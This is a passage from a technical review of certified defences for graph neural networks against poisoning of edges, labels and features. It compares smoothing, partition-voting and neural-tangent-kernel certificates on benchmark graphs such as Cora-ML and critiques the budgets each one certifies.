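The conversion works because the noise partly hides the attacker's changes. Wang and colleagues take the general formula from earlier work, but the case of one changed pair is short enough to work through here. The pair has its original status in a share β of the original graph's copies, but in only 1 − β of the altered graph's copies. In the worst case, the winning class gets all its votes from copies of this kind first, and only the remaining p − β from the others, which become β/(1 − β) times as common after the change. Its probability on the altered graph is then

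(1 − β) + (p − β) · β/(1 − β),

and the prediction is safe if this exceeds ½. With β = 0.9, a p of 0.95 gives 0.55 and certifies one change, while a p of 0.94 gives 0.46 and certifies nothing.

More noise lowers the required vote share p but distorts the graph more. On Cora, β = 0.9 would add about 310,000 random links to the 5,069 real ones. The β of 0.999 that Wang and colleagues used for their attack weights would add a hundredth as many, but p would then have to exceed 0.9995.

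To cover poisoning, Wang and colleagues treat training and prediction together as one function of the graph. They train a separate model on each noisy copy, and each model votes. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about how the function works, and the same models can be used for every test node. But with β = 0.999, certifying a single change at 95% confidence requires training about 6,000 models, all of which must agree. Wang and colleagues trained 20 models when they used certified size as an attack weight. With that many models, p can't exceed 0.86, so the sizes behind those weights are very unlikely to be valid guarantees.

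### Partition and voting

In 2021, Levine and Feizi proposed a different approach for images, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned item affects only the classifier whose part contains it. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to graphs with a method called PGNNCert.

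Suppose that 30 of 50 classifiers vote for one class and 12 for the next, and that each edge change can alter one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. After eight changes, the count is 22 to 20 and the prediction stands. After nine it is 21 to 21, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. In general, the prediction survives

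⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

changes, where n₁ and n₂ are the two vote counts and t is 1 if a tie would go against the leader and 0 otherwise. Here the formula gives eight or nine. Changing one of the other eight votes is less useful to the attacker, since it closes the gap by only one.

The proof requires splitting the graph so that changing one edge can't move other edges to different subgraphs. PGNNCert turns the numbers of an edge's two nodes into a string, applies a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any string into a seemingly random number), and uses the remainder after dividing the result by 50 to pick the subgraph. Adding or deleting an edge then affects exactly one subgraph. Unlike a guarantee from smoothing, this one holds with certainty, provided that training is deterministic.

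Adding a node with 30 links could still affect 30 subgraphs. A second version of PGNNCert therefore treats each link as two directed ones and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same subgraph. In the other subgraphs, the new node can't send anything to its neighbours, so it changes at most one vote however many links it has. But an ordinary edge change now affects two votes, so a lead that survives eight added nodes survives only four edge changes.

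Li and colleagues labelled 30% of the nodes and used 50 subgraphs by default. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack.

| Graph | Ordinary GCN | PGNNCert, split by edge | PGNNCert, split by node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73 | 68 | 68 |
| Citeseer | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| PubMed | 86 | 83 | 85 |
| Amazon Computers | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Clean accuracy falls by at most five points. With the graph split by node into 60 subgraphs, certified accuracy on Cora-ML was 58.8% at an attack size of 25, down from 67.5% at zero. Under Li and colleagues' theorem, a size of 25 covers 25 added nodes or 12 edge changes, although they describe it as 25 arbitrary edges and nodes.

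They also certified the classification of whole graphs, such as proteins, where each training example is a separate graph. They compared their method with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the training graphs. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent by the number of changed edges.

| Dataset and method | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, bagging | 75.6 | 20.5 | 0 | 0 |
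| Proteins, split by edge | 74.4 | 51.8 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Proteins, split by node | 77.8 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 0 |
| DD, bagging | 78.5 | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
| DD, split by edge | 79.2 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 6.3 |
| DD, split by node | 77.1 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

PGNNCert is clearly better than bagging, but the budgets it certifies are tiny. The training half of Proteins contains about 40,000 edges, and the guarantee no longer holds once an attacker can change 15 of them.

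### Subgraphs with almost no edges

The certified accuracy on Cora-ML looks much stronger, but the classifiers agree largely because they can hardly use the graph. A certified size of 25 requires at least 50 of the 60 classifiers to agree. They all have the same features and labels, but each has only about 280 directed links among 2,995 nodes, so at least nine in ten nodes receive no information from any neighbour.

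Edge changes can't affect a classifier that uses only node features. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a certificate against edge changes useful only where its certified accuracy exceeds that classifier's accuracy. By this standard, they call PGNNCert's edge certificates vacuous. They also dispute its claim to cover altered features in node classification. Every node is in all the subgraphs, so a labelled node with false features can mislead every classifier, even those whose subgraphs contain none of its edges.

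ST-GPA adds edges to the nearly empty subgraphs. Each classifier trains a GNN on its few edges, links the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently puts in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the result. The guarantee still holds because each classifier adds edges using only its own edges, the features and the labels, so a false edge affects only one vote.

Splitting the data also leaves each classifier with too few labels. If 40% of Cora-ML's nodes are labelled and the data is split into 281 parts, each classifier gets four labels on average for seven classes. With 80 parts, simple voting reached about 40% accuracy or slightly less, compared with 79% for a GCN trained on all the data. To certify against false labels, ST-GPA splits the labels but gives every classifier the whole graph. It spreads the few labels along the edges, then adds a GNN's most confident predictions as further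 pseudo-labels. Across three GNN architectures, clean accuracy was around 80% with the labels split, 76% with the edges split and 67% with both split.

No budget above half the number of classifiers can be certified, even if they all agree. Gosch and colleagues used 800 parts for edges, so ST-GPA can certify at most 400 changes. On Cora-ML, each part has about ten original edges, so the final GNN must learn mostly from the features, the labels and the added links. Running the same procedure with no original edges would be a stricter test than the features-only model, since edge changes couldn't affect its results either.

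ST-GPA also assumes homophily, because it adds links between nodes that seem to share a class. Adding these links takes a lot of computation. The label certificate scales to the arXiv graph, but the edge certificate does not.

### Certificates from the neural tangent kernel

Voting certifies an ensemble rather than the GNN that someone may already be using, whereas kernel-based certificates analyse how a single model trains. They rely on the neural tangent kernel, which gives each pair of nodes a number Qᵢⱼ that measures how strongly training on node i moves the prediction for node j. Qᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of the model's outputs at i and j with respect to the weights, averaged over random initial weights.

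For an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss, training gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, that uses this kernel. With two classes, labelled yᵢ = 1 or −1, the prediction for node t is the sign of

Σ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ,

summed over the labelled nodes, where training determines the αᵢ. The SVM's training problem is convex, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. The certificate puts these conditions in place of the inner optimisation, which turns the attacker's two nested problems into one. A solver then looks for the alteration that pushes the sum furthest towards the other sign. If even that one leaves the sign unchanged, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

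*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to node features. Its certificate, QPCert, covers attacks that move the features of chosen nodes by a limited distance but don't change edges or labels. QPCert gave useful guarantees even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, where any certificate that allows unlimited changes would guarantee nothing. When the attacker could alter only unlabelled nodes, nearly all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a features-only network at small distances, even though such an attack can't affect that network's training. QPCert bounds each kernel entry separately, so its guarantees are too pessimistic at larger distances.

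Changing labels doesn't change the kernel, so the worst case can be computed exactly rather than bounded. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) does this for infinitely wide networks. The experiment used the two largest classes of Cora-ML with ten labelled nodes in each, so a 5% budget allows one false label. At that budget, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, a GNN that spreads predictions over long distances, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a features-only network. Using the edges makes a model more robust here because the attacker can't alter them.

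Neither certificate requires noise or splitting, so neither reduces clean accuracy comparably. For a real network, however, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough. The bound on the difference between the two models shrinks in proportion to ln w/√w for width w, so widening a network from 1,000 to 100,000 units reduces the bound only about sixfold. The solver's work can also grow exponentially with the number of labels. Exact label certificates scale only to graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer, with at most 100 to 200 labelled nodes.

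### One node or the whole test set

A per-node certificate is computed against the worst attack on each node separately, but an untargeted attacker has to choose one altered graph for all of them. Suppose the budget is one false label, and the label that would flip node A's prediction is different from the one that would flip node B's. Neither node can be certified individually, so certified accuracy on the two is zero. Yet no attack within the budget can flip both, so a certificate for the pair would guarantee that at least one prediction survives.

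When an attacker controlled four of the 20 labels in the two-class Cora-ML dataset, the per-node certificate of Sabanayagam and colleagues could not certify any node for any GNN. Their collective certificate, which finds the largest number of predictions that a single set of false labels can flip, guaranteed that more than 40% would stay the same. For a GCN, the guaranteed share was 86.4% with one false label, 55.6% with two and 46.8% with three. These figures count all unchanged predictions, right or wrong, and come from samples of 50 test nodes.

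The most robust model can also depend on whether the certificate is per-node or collective. With two false labels, APPNP had the best per-node result, and SGC, the linearised GCN, had the best collective one. For some models, the collective guarantee hardly fell between intermediate budgets, which Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain. With SGC and APPNP, it dropped by only 0.8 points from four false labels to five.

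Voting certificates are pessimistic for the same reason. An attacker with nine changes can corrupt nine of the 50 classifiers, but those nine may have voted for the correct class at one node and against it at another. Per-node certified accuracy is therefore a valid but loose lower bound on accuracy under an untargeted attack.

### Certified budgets beside attack budgets

The table shows what each certificate covers in node classification and the largest budget at which it certified at least one prediction in the experiments above.

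| Certificate | The attacker may change | Not covered | Largest possible budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGNNCert, split by edge | Edges; unlabelled nodes, counted by their links | Labels | 25 edges |
| PGNNCert, split by node | Edges; unlabelled nodes with any number of links | Labels | 12 edges or 25 nodes, with 50 subgraphs |
| ST-GPA | Edges, labels or both | Features, added nodes | 400 edges; 40 labels on Cora-ML, 250 on PubMed |
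| QPCert | Features, within a set distance | Edges, labels, added nodes | Small changes to all labelled nodes |
| Exact label certificate, per node | Labels | Edges, features, added nodes | 3 of 20 labels on two-class Cora-ML, for most models |

A standard 5% attack makes 253 changes on Cora and 399 on Cora-ML. PGNNCert certifies against 25 edge changes, which is 0.3% of the edges in its version of Cora-ML. Certifying against 399 changes would take at least 798 classifiers in complete agreement. That is just within ST-GPA's ceiling, but only for nodes on which practically every classifier agrees.

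Li and colleagues also tested PGNNCert beyond its guarantee, using Metattack to make 40 changes to Cora-ML, and accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.1%. This test provides little evidence about how PGNNCert performs between the certified budget and the usual attack budgets, because 40 changes are about 0.5% of the edges, and even at 1% the strongest version of Metattack raised an ordinary GCN's error by 0.4 points.

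Certificates against added nodes fit some real attackers better. A fraudster with 25 fake accounts is within the limit of PGNNCert's split by node, however many links each account has. In tests with five links per added node, this version had higher certified accuracy than earlier smoothing-based certificates, while the split by edge did worse than the best of them.
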